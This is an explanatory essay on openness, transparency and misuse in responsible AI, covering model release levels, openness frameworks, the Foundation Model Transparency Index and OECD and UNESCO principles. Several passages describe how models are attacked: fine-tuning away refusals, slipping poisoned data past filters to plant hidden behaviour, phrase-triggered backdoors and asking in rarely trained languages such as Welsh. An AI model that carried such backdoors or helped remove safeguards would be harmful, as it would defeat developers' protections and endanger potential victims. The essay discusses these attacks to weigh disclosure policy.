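# Transparency, openness and misuse in responsible AI

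## How AI models are built, released and opened

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of giving people outside a developer access to an AI system's code, data or methods, or to the file of learned numbers that makes it work. Many people count openness as part of responsible AI, the principles and practices meant to make the development and use of AI safe, fair and accountable. Many also expect responsible developers to prevent misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. These expectations can conflict, because the access that lets a researcher check a model can also let a criminal run it. How much they conflict depends on which parts a developer releases and on what terms.

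### What a model consists of

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, begins as an architecture, a design written in software for turning an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values. These values, called model weights or parameters, start out random, so the untrained model produces gibberish. Training code then takes text from the training data and has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The code compares the prediction with the real text, calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, and makes those changes. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned. *Introducing Olmicro*, a November 2026 announcement from the American research institute Ai2, describes a small model with 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 trained it on 5.27 trillion tokens, which took about a week on 16 machines with eight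 specialised chips each.

This first phase produces a model that continues text. Developers usually then train it to answer questions, using example conversations and ratings of its answers, and at this stage they also teach it to refuse some requests. When they offer the model as a product, they add system instructions, which the model receives before the user's input and which set its role, tone and limits. These instructions are not part of the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can write different instructions or none.

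Researchers who have the training data can search it for private records, copyrighted books or dangerous material, and can check whether it contains questions from a test. The training code shows how the developer filtered the data and ran the training. With both the data and the code, and enough computing power, another laboratory could build a model close to the original. System instructions help explain why a product behaves differently from its underlying model. Documentation usually means a technical report, a model card (intended uses, test results, known risks) and a data card (the contents of a dataset and how the developer collected it). These documents give the developer's own account, which readers can check only if they have some of the other parts.

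The weights matter most for misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that they are the result of a very expensive training process and that access to them is the key to repurposing a model. Anyone who copies the file gets the trained weights without paying for the training. With the weights and inference code, the comparatively short program that runs a trained model, a person can use the model on any input, examine its internal workings and change it.

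The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. It uses the procedure described above but starts from a model that already knows the language, so a few thousand examples can shift the model's behaviour, whereas the original training took trillions of tokens. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write discharge letters in the house style. Someone else might fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with full answers, so that it stops refusing such requests. Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal cost and effort, and they cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

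Most people use AI models on the developer's servers, which receive their text, run the model and send back the answer. Users never receive the model's weights, and the developer can log or filter their requests, close their accounts, or replace the model at any time. Some developers also let customers fine-tune models this way, but the altered weights stay on the developer's servers. When someone downloads a model and runs it on hardware they choose, the developer sees none of that use.

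A model's size partly limits who can do that. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company's flagship model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file would take up about 2.8 terabytes, and no ordinary computer could run the model. But a determined user can rent suitable machines, so size mainly makes independent use more expensive.

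### Degrees of release

Developers have several options between keeping everything private and publishing everything. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six, based on how developers released models from 2018 to 2022. Irene Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models. The examples in the table show how each model was first released.

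| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can do about misuse | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Keep full control | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | A smaller or limited version first, more later | Study harms and watch for abuse between stages | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Withdraw access; restrict what users can do | Midjourney |
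| Cloud or API (a channel through which other programs send requests) | Automated queries, sometimes fine-tuning | Track users, cap their request rates, revoke access | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Little; users are hard to track and can disable filters | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every part | Very little | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Solaiman finds that, in general, more open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder for anyone to control. The levels in the table don't form a strict scale, because staged release is a schedule and the other five are kinds of access. A developer can move from one kind of access to another in stages. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the model in four sizes over nine months. Developers can also gate a hosted, API or downloadable model by admitting only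 approved users. Gating works poorly for downloads, because an approved user can pass the file on. Leaks can also disrupt a staged release, as happened in 2022 when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and the weights leaked 12 days later.

Solaiman's gradient measures access. It has much less to say about the legal terms on which people get that access, or about exactly which parts a "downloadable" release must include. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, took up both points. They use "completeness" for how many of a model's parts the developer releases, and keep "openness" for whether the licences on those parts let anyone use, change and share them freely. They list 17 parts and sort releases into three cumulative classes:

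- Class III, "Open Model", covers the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. Sample outputs are optional.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data, and supporting libraries.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds a full research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Log files and similar metadata are optional.

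A Class III release lets outsiders use and adapt a model. A Class II release also lets them test the developer's claims, and only a Class I release lets them follow how the model was made from start to finish. A release earns no class if the licence for the weights rules out certain uses, whatever else the developer publishes. White and colleagues call such a release "source-available". Solaiman ranks BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand volunteer researchers built in public, as fully open, but White and colleagues do not consider it open because its licence restricts use.

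The two rankings answer different questions, so both can be right. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma conclude in *Unbundling AI Openness* that a single scale cannot describe how open an AI system is. A single scale worked for ordinary software because openness depended on the source code and its licence. An AI system has data, model files, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure, and a developer can open or close each of them separately. Their matrix is more accurate than a single scale but harder to use in conversation, which is probably why people still use the scale.

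Three models from the autumn of 2026 show the range. Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed model, available at the hosted and API levels. Anyone can pay to query it, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, but Anthropic keeps the weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards (measures that stop or discourage misuse) in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to organisations that have applied for access to do beneficial work in those fields. Anthropic can offer the same model both publicly and through gated access only because it has not released the weights.

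Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro can be downloaded. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced it on 23 October 2026 as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, available at first through the company's apps and API. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November. The download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the company's own licence and gives the commands for running the model independently. The model could reach Class III only if that licence allowed every use and the required documentation came on equally free terms.

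Ai2's Olmicro is at the fully open end of the spectrum. Ai2 published five models together with their training data, training code, evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which is the kind of material Class I requires. The largest Olmicro model is about a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, partly because Ai2 built the suite for researchers with modest hardware. Ai2 also released its larger Olmo 3 family in 2025, with what the paper *Olmo 3* calls "the entire model flow". But nobody has yet published a model of Kimi's size as completely as Ai2 publishes its own.

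### What "open source" requires

Developers often call a model "open source" when they have released only its weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, tried to settle the meaning with its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under version 1.0, anybody may use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose and without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information".

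The definition's central compromise is its requirement for data information. Developers need not publish every dataset, but they must describe all the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". They must include where the data came from, how they selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get any that is public or for sale. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four cases. Developers must share data that they can legally reshare. They must say where to find data that is merely public and data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee. They must describe data that nobody may share, such as medical records, closely enough that a hospital, for example, could assemble a matching set from its own patients. The answers are stricter about reshareable data than the definition, which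 asks only for a listing of publicly available data.

Critics of the compromise argue that open-source AI has to come with its training data, just as open-source software has to come with its source code. Without the data, they say, nobody can fully reproduce the system or check it for hidden flaws. The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison because people who modify a trained model start from its weights and use the training and data-processing code, and seldom go back to the original text. The volunteers who helped draft the definition also judged the code more important than the data for modifying a model.

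All Things Open, a website for open-source developers, says that a duty to publish datasets could force developers to break the law, because European copyright exceptions allow them to train on protected works but not to redistribute them. The Open Source Initiative adds in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that such a duty would leave open projects worse off than secretive ones, which can train on the same material without disclosing it.

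These replies are convincing about modifying a system but much weaker about studying it. The Initiative concedes that shareable data offers the best way to study a model. An auditor cannot tell from a description, however careful, whether a particular patient's file or virology paper was used in training. The "skilled person" test is also hard to apply, because the only sure way to show that a description suffices is to pay for a second training run. Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director, called version 1.0 a starting point, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported. Others object to any pass-or-fail definition. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, criticises a "one size fits all" approach and says he would prefer a spectrum.

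Few well-known models meet the definition. When volunteers tested models against it, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, most of them built by research groups. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have met it with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not meet it. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* names two obstacles for Llama, both typical: Meta did not disclose how it chose its data sources, and it wrote its own modified licence.

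Most such models are more accurately called open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights, whether or not the developer has published anything else. White and colleagues found that most developers release only the architecture and final weights. Critics call it openwashing when developers advertise these models as open source. Developers have reasons to withhold data and training methods, since these are what competitors would most like to see and datasets may contain private or copyrighted material. Some developers also neglect licensing. About 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence, which leaves users unsure what they may legally do with them.

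Meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI would not make a model any safer from abuse. The definition requires that people be free to use a system "for any purpose", so a licence that meets it cannot forbid harmful uses. The Initiative treats responsible development as a separate issue.

### One file, two users

Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing it. The company also trained a version that kept the material and compared the two on an internal test in which a model has to attack programs through real security holes. The version trained with the material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the published version on 81%, and the older Kimi K3 on 33.3%.

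Suppose a university's security group downloads the model to audit it. The group runs thousands of attack tasks, fine-tunes a copy to see how much of the missing skill comes back, and publishes the results, all without needing Moonshot's permission. Suppose an extortion gang also downloads the file, fine-tunes it in the same way, and uses it to attack a hospital's network. Moonshot cannot see what either group is doing, and it cannot take the file back from the gang while leaving it with the university.

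## How transparency differs from openness

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it published both the weights and the model's scores on its hacking test. Publishing the weights was openness, because it gave outsiders part of the system itself. Publishing the scores was transparency, which means disclosing information about a system, its making, its testing and its effects. An extortion gang can run the model if it has the weights, while the scores only give it information, though that may still be useful if they show that the model is good at hacking.

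Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, defining transparency as public access to information and openness as public access to at least the model's weights. In *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), members of the team use "open" to describe models and "transparent" to describe companies. A company can therefore release a model's weights without disclosing anything else about what it does.

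Other writers, including Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, use "transparency" and "openness" interchangeably. This is understandable because some acts are both transparent and open. A developer that publishes its training data releases part of the system and also tells the public what the model learned from. But most disclosures, such as a report of test results, give outsiders no part of the system to run or examine.

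### Open but opaque, closed but informative

The table sorts 13 companies by whether they published their flagship model's weights and whether they scored above or below the 2025 index's average of 40.69 out of 100.

| | More transparent than average | Less transparent than average |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | IBM (95), AI21 Labs (66) | DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) |
| **Closed weights** | Writer (72), Anthropic (46), Google (41) | Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), Mistral (18), xAI (14), Midjourney (14) |

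The dividing line is arbitrary in the middle, where two points separate Google from Amazon, but Writer and DeepSeek are the clearest cases. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, kept its model's weights private but disclosed how much computing power, energy and water it used for training, and put the model's cost at $7 million to $8 million. DeepSeek let anyone download its R1 model but earned no points for information about how people use it, what effects it has, or how the company monitors problems after release.

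The labels apply only to the model that the researchers scored. Mistral counts as closed because its flagship was Mistral Medium 3, although the company has published the weights of other models.

### What the index measures

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people build many products on. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company has publicly disclosed a particular piece of information. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

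The team contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their own practices. The team compiled reports for six others it considered too important to omit, using an AI agent to help find documents. Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their scores or add disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

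IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and it gave outside parties access to the data. xAI and Midjourney, which each scored 14, disclosed nothing about their training data or their models' risks. Their points came partly from things that every company published, such as terms of use and a log of changes.

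Companies were most secretive about how they built their models, earning on average 27% of the points for resources, against 46% for the model and 49% for its use. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published risk test results when they released the model. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much of a good score came from training on the answers.

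The average had been 58 in 2024. The 17-point fall overstates how much companies changed, because 55 of the indicators were new, another 36 were substantially different, and several had become stricter. The team also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, before adjusting for the harder questions.

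Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of an earlier model's training data but didn't do so for its new model. Meta, whose score dropped from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). However, IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16.

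No 2026 edition has appeared, so the latest scores describe models that several of these companies have since replaced.

### Does openness make companies more transparent?

The five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. The researchers conclude that openness "correlates with" transparency but doesn't guarantee it. Even the correlation is fragile, because IBM and AI21 Labs pull up the open group's average. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, probably the best-known open developers of 2025, all score in the bottom half. The closed companies have the higher median, 37 compared with 32 for the open ones.

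A company's customers may affect its transparency more than its release policy does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks and so want to know more about it. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the effects of customers and release policy, but both of the transparent open developers sell to businesses, which suggests that customers matter more.

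The scoring also favours open developers a little, since publishing weights earns a point by itself. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of how developers document the first phase of training, has a similar problem because the availability of code and data helps decide both which models count as open source and how well they score. The index's choice of companies has the opposite effect, because it leaves out non-profit and academic developers such as Ai2, which are often the most open.

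*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scores companies on what they disclose, so it cannot show whether they behave well. One indicator covers how a company pays the people who produce its training data and what protections they have. A company that discloses poor wages earns the same point as one that discloses good wages. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming the firm that does. The paper's list of limitations includes the warning that "Transparency does not equate to responsibility" and the risk that companies will disclose information to create an illusion of progress.

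Scores also reflect the effort companies put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. This is partly because companies released new information in their reports, as the index is meant to encourage. Still, a company may score low because it didn't take part, and its statements may be unaudited even if it scores high.

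### Four questions about one model

Suppose a journalist downloads Llama 4, the model that earned Meta its 31 points, and wants to know four things about it.

The weights contain no list of the data Meta used. The journalist can prompt the model to repeat passages it has memorised, but this produces only fragments. Tests of whether a particular text was in the training data generally work poorly on foundation models, and Zingg and colleagues report that having the weights makes these tests only slightly stronger. To find out what Meta used, the journalist needs documents or the data itself. Meta disclosed how much data it used, but not the mix of languages or subjects.

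Even if a developer published a large model's whole training dataset, outsiders would have no practical way to confirm that it produced the published weights. Training involves randomness, so running the same code on the same data again produces different weights, and few organisations could afford to repeat the training. With ordinary open-source software, by contrast, outsiders can often rebuild the program and compare it with the original bit by bit.

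The weights are the best source for learning how the model behaves. The journalist can ask the model thousands of questions, fine-tune it, or examine its internal workings, and can be sure of testing the same model that others have downloaded. With a closed model, the company might be serving a different version from the one it advertised, or might change it later. But testing can't cover every input. Someone could have trained the model to misbehave only when the input contains a particular phrase, and Zingg and colleagues conclude that such a backdoor is hard to find even with both the weights and the data.

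The journalist who wants to know what Meta's safety tests found can run new tests but can't recover the old results from the weights. Only documents can show what Meta knew when it decided to release the model, and Meta did not publish risk results at release. The four companies that did were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, two of which kept their weights closed. An outsider judging a release decision may therefore learn more from a closed developer's report than from an open developer's weights.

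The journalist can't learn from the weights or the existing documents who is harmed when people use the model. The weights carry no record of what people do with their copies, and a company can't report what it hasn't measured. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) shows how little anyone has published on this. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, universities and civil-society groups, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports about 13 developers. It assessed the developers on 19 activities grouped under four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and rule-breaking, and sharing feedback from users (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

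Partnership on AI found that the leading companies had made significant progress in reporting on usage, so the public knows more about what people do with AI and how it may affect jobs. It rated the leaders' progress in reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate and everyone else's as limited. Developers report AI-related child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse, and of harm in general, is unknown.

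Openness can make this last question harder to answer. A company that runs its own service can study why and how people use its model, and Partnership on AI says it can do so without compromising their privacy. Meta can do that for its own products, but not for copies of Llama 4 on other people's machines. Guidance exists on how open developers should report effects, but Partnership on AI found that it is difficult to put into practice and that reporting suffers as a result. Better evidence would probably have to come from the firms that host open models, and from the hospitals, police forces and researchers who see the harm directly.

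### Openwashing

Openwashing is presenting a system as open while withholding parts that people need to study or rebuild it. Michelle Thorne, who studies Internet policy, coined the word in 2009, modeling it on "greenwashing". A developer that publishes only a model's weights is openwashing if it calls the result "open source" and takes credit for scrutiny that the release doesn't allow, but not if it says plainly that it published only the weights. Özcan and colleagues find that the "open source" label often makes advanced models sound more transparent than they are.

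Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the Open Source AI Definition requires. By contrast, Zingg and colleagues list 13 models or model families with open weights, data and training methods, including Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, though the developers of several held back some of the data. And much of the data for the later stages of training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 came from other AI models, whose own training may be secret.

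Licences can mislead in a similar way. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, 2026) audited 6,664 models whose labels suggested that anyone could freely use, change and share them. Of these, 95.8% lacked the licence text needed to make the label legally effective, which looks more like carelessness than deceit.

Many users know what open models lack. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own computers. Its members openly discuss missing data and restrictive licences, but most couldn't afford to retrain a large model even if nothing were missing, so they care more about whether they can run and adapt it. The study still supports protecting the term "open source", but asks critics to be more precise about what counts as openwashing. This is a fair point about experienced users, but a minister or a newspaper reader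 is much easier to mislead.

The confusion matters because accountability and misuse depend on different parts of a release. To hold a developer to account, outsiders need training data, test results, evidence of harm and, for some purposes, the weights, whereas a criminal mainly needs the weights. If a developer calls a weights-only release "open source", people may credit it with all the benefits of full disclosure, even though the release creates most of the misuse risk and gives outsiders only some of what they need to check the developer's work. The confusion can also lead critics who fear open weights to oppose publishing datasets and test reports, which would usually help a criminal far less.

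### When disclosure helps misusers

Documents can still help people do harm, though Google's example of this is weak. Google gave misuse as one reason for not telling the index how much computing power it had used, saying that specific numbers, in combination with other details, "could help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach". But its answer was at least as much about competitors and trade secrets, and IBM and Writer published the same kind of figure. Knowing how many calculations went into a model doesn't help anyone get a dangerous answer out of it. Anthropic declined to disclose information on 27 indicators and cited only competition and intellectual property.

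Information about safeguards poses a more serious risk. Many developers filter harmful documents out of their training data. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which attackers who knew how a filter worked could write material that got past it and planted hidden behaviour in the model. They also report some evidence that attackers succeed more often when they have access to a model's guardrails, the measures that block harmful requests and answers.

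Even a breakdown of the training data by language, which earns a point on the index, could help an attacker. Models are more likely to answer harmful requests in languages that were rare in their training, and the breakdown shows which languages those are. It would probably help only a little, since an attacker could try several languages anyway. A precise report of a failure would help more. Suppose a company reports that its filter blocks 99% of requests for weapon-making instructions in English but only 70% in Welsh. A hospital choosing a model needs to know that the protection is uneven, but someone who wants the instructions could learn from the same report to ask in Welsh.

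What the company should do depends partly on whether the model is closed. If it is, the company can improve the filter first and publish the figures afterwards, when they are much less useful to an attacker. If the weights are public, the company can't make anyone install the new filter or delete an old copy. But someone with the weights can often remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, so they have less need for a report on where those refusals fail. Detailed disclosure of a weak point is therefore most dangerous when the model is closed and the company hasn't yet fixed the problem.

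The amount of detail also matters. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed to the index how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level reduces security little or not at all, and they note that Anthropic and Google, which had cited security elsewhere, both earned the point. A company need not publish a plan of its network to say that several people must approve any copying of the weights. Instructions for a dangerous research method are harder to make safe by omitting detail, because their usefulness depends on it.

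A developer can also tell some readers more than others, for example by publishing a summary and giving the full test results to a government body or an important customer. The index counts only public disclosure. Weights are harder to share selectively because copies are so easy to pass on. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure, which it argues can't create public trust by itself. People who see only the summary can't tell whether a company left out details because they would help an attacker or because they would embarrass the company.

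## What published principles of responsible AI require

By mid-2019, governments, companies and campaign groups had published more than a hundred statements of principle on AI. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 112 of them from 25 countries. Most of the statements included transparency as a principle, and most included avoiding harm. Far fewer included making code, data or models freely available.

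### The early lists

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents for the larger of two well-known reviews. They searched websites that list such documents, ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles", and followed up references until 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then sorted the tags into 11 broad principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84.

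Transparency here covered disclosure of any kind, as well as explainability, which means being able to give reasons for what a system does. Among people who wanted more disclosure, some wanted to know a system's limitations, and others its possible effects or how much money had gone into it. Jobin and colleagues cite only three documents for the disclosure of source code, from a working group of the European Greens, Britain's Institute of Business Ethics and a Council of Europe body on the justice system.

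Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) coded 36 prominent documents by hand for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* and counted open source separately. Transparency or explainability in some form appeared in 94% of the documents, and transparency in the narrower sense of making oversight possible appeared in 72%. Open-source data and algorithms appeared in only ten documents (28%).

Ten documents out of 36 is still a much larger share than three out of 84. Part of the gap probably comes from the categories, since Fjeld and colleagues counted open data as well as code. Jobin and colleagues also put some related requests under other principles, such as calls for fair access to AI and to data, which they put under justice. Counting only requests made under transparency may therefore understate support for openness, but in both counts only a minority of documents asked for it.

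The 60 documents on avoiding harm are mainly about discrimination, breaches of privacy and physical injury, and preventing misuse is a less prominent concern. Jobin and colleagues cite six documents that deal with deliberate misuse, such as cyberwarfare and malicious hacking. This is not very surprising, because a criminal could do much less with a language model in early 2019 than now.

Nineteen of the 84 documents came from private companies, including OpenAI and Google. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its research, but that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future and sharing safety research to become more important. In its 2018 principles, which it has since revised, Google promised to share knowledge about AI "responsibly" and to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications. Neither company promised to release its models,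 and each would decide for itself how much it could safely share.

These counts are limited evidence about ethics. A passing mention of transparency counts as much as a detailed duty. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents, while no African or South American country appeared except through international bodies. Schiff and colleagues found meaningful differences between documents from the public, private and non-profit sectors. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Unlike an audit, a technical solution usually doesn't require a company to let outsiders in. The reviews show that people who wrote down what responsible AI involves usually mentioned transparency and seldom mentioned openness, but they can't show whether those people were right.

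### The current OECD and UNESCO texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019. It has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and again in May 2024, and one aim of the second revision was to address misuse.

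Its principle on transparency applies to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, including those that deploy or operate it. They should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". This information should give people a general understanding of what a system can and can't do, and tell them when they are dealing with one. Where feasible and useful, it should also explain in plain language what data and reasoning led to a result. Anyone harmed by a system should get enough information to challenge its output. If a bank's AI rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant needs to know the basis for the decision, which few applicants could work out from the model's weights.

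Under the text, AI actors should have safeguards against "intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse" that suit the context and match the state of the art. Systems should not pose unreasonable risks under foreseeable use or misuse. People should also be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

It is unclear how a developer could meet this requirement with open weights, since it can't decommission other people's copies. The OECD tells AI actors to apply the principles "according to their respective roles", so perhaps each person who runs a copy must be able to switch it off. A hospital could easily comply, but an extortion gang would ignore the rule. Alternatively, the duty might rest with the developer, who would then breach it by publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The reference to roles makes the first reading more natural, but under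 that reading no responsible party controls the copies most likely to cause harm. The OECD also qualifies the rule with "as appropriate", which leaves room for both readings.

The OECD mentions openness only in the advice to governments that accompanies its five AI principles. Governments should "consider" investing public money in open-source tools and in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy, and should encourage private investment in both. A company can satisfy all five principles without ever publishing model weights. A later OECD paper for policymakers treated openness as a matter of degree, with benefits and risks for governments to balance, according to the abstract in drwebdomain.blog's *AI Openness* (2025).

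The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is also voluntary, but it is more sympathetic to sharing. UNESCO's General Conference adopted it in November 2021. One of its objectives is "equitable access to developments and knowledge in the field of AI", with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries. The preamble mentions freedom of research and the need for access to data, but also the need to mitigate potential misuse. Equitable access could mean publishing weights that a university in Nairobi can adapt, or selling that university cheap use of a closed model.

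UNESCO's ten principles include transparency and explainability, safety and security, and "do no harm", but not "openness". Its summary, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, advises that the level of transparency should fit the context because transparency may conflict with privacy, safety and security. If these concerns sometimes limit the duty to disclose information, a duty to release the system itself could hardly be stricter.

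The OECD has since written more detailed guidance for companies. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026) sets out six steps. A company should:

1. build responsible conduct into its policies and management;
2. identify the harm it does or might do;
3. stop, prevent or reduce that harm;
4. track the results;
5. communicate what it has done;
6. provide or help with a remedy where appropriate.

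These steps include both disclosure and prevention, and a company can't substitute one for the other. The OECD says all its members, 17 partner governments and the European Union back the guidance, which remains voluntary.

The guidance covers companies that supply data, code or models, including those that contribute to open-source libraries. Companies are therefore expected to consider what harm their work might do even if they give it away. The extent of their responsibility is less clear. The OECD asks companies to address harm that they cause, contribute to, or are directly linked to through business relationships. A stranger who downloads a file probably has no business relationship with the developer, but the developer might still have contributed to any harm the stranger does with it.

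OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, welcomes the guidance's emphasis on consulting affected people but says it gives too few examples of harm. It also objects that the OECD does not specifically name repressive governments as potential misusers. A government can misuse a closed model it has bought as well as an open one it has downloaded, so a company can't assume that keeping a model's weights private will prevent such misuse.

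### Being answerable and preventing harm

Early documents often use the phrase "responsible AI", but Jobin and colleagues found that hardly anyone defined responsibility. Some writers wanted to settle in advance who would be liable for harm, while others wanted to examine the processes that might lead to it. A developer is answerable if outsiders can find out what it did, object, and get a response. It prevents foreseeable harm if it works out what could go wrong and takes reasonable steps to stop it, whether or not anyone complains.

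A developer could be accountable without preventing harm, or the reverse. One company might report honestly that its model is good at writing malicious software, answer every question about its tests, and publish the weights anyway. It would be accountable, but it would have done little to prevent harm. Another company might block nearly all misuse while telling the public nothing and ignoring complaints. It would prevent harm, at least for now, but nobody outside the company could check.

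Openness lets outsiders examine a system for themselves, but answerability also requires someone with a duty to reply. Publishing a model can make it harder to tell who has that duty. Suppose the bank that rejected the loan application had downloaded an open-weight model and paid a contractor to fine-tune it on old lending decisions. The applicant's lawyer can hire an expert to examine the original model, but the bank's altered version is private. The developer and the contractor can each blame the other's training of the model. Under the OECD's principles, each of them is accountable for its own role, and the most useful disclosure would have to come from the bank.

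The effect of openness on harm depends a good deal on whether the person running the model wants the harm to happen. A hospital doesn't want its software to misread scans of dark skin, so if outside researchers find this fault in an open model and publish a correction, the hospital has good reason to install it. A fraudster has no reason to install a correction that stops a model from writing convincing fake invoices. Openness can therefore help prevent accidents and bias in a model while also making that model easier to misuse.

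This may explain why the early lists contain so little about a conflict. Jobin and colleagues found that writers presented transparency mainly as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. That makes sense if the harms are discrimination and error, which most users want to avoid, but it works less well for deliberate misuse. They also noted that the guidelines left unclear which principle should take priority in a conflict. The OECD doesn't rank its principles either, calling them "complementary" and asking people to consider them as a whole.

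### Four meanings of "part of responsible AI"

Someone who calls openness part of responsible AI could mean that it is good in itself, a means to other goods, a default that good reasons can override, or an optional way of being responsible. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences for a dangerous model.

If openness is good in itself, it has some value even when nobody benefits from it. Suppose two developers' models do exactly the same good and harm and leave power in the same hands, but only one developer publishes its weights. Only someone who values openness for itself would think that developer did better. Arguments about outside scrutiny or the spread of power don't show that openness is good in itself, because they are about its effects. A better argument would be that people are entitled to study and change the technology that governs their lives, whether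 or not they ever do so. But this entitlement would still have to be weighed against other people's claim to protection, so even someone who accepts it could oppose a particular release.

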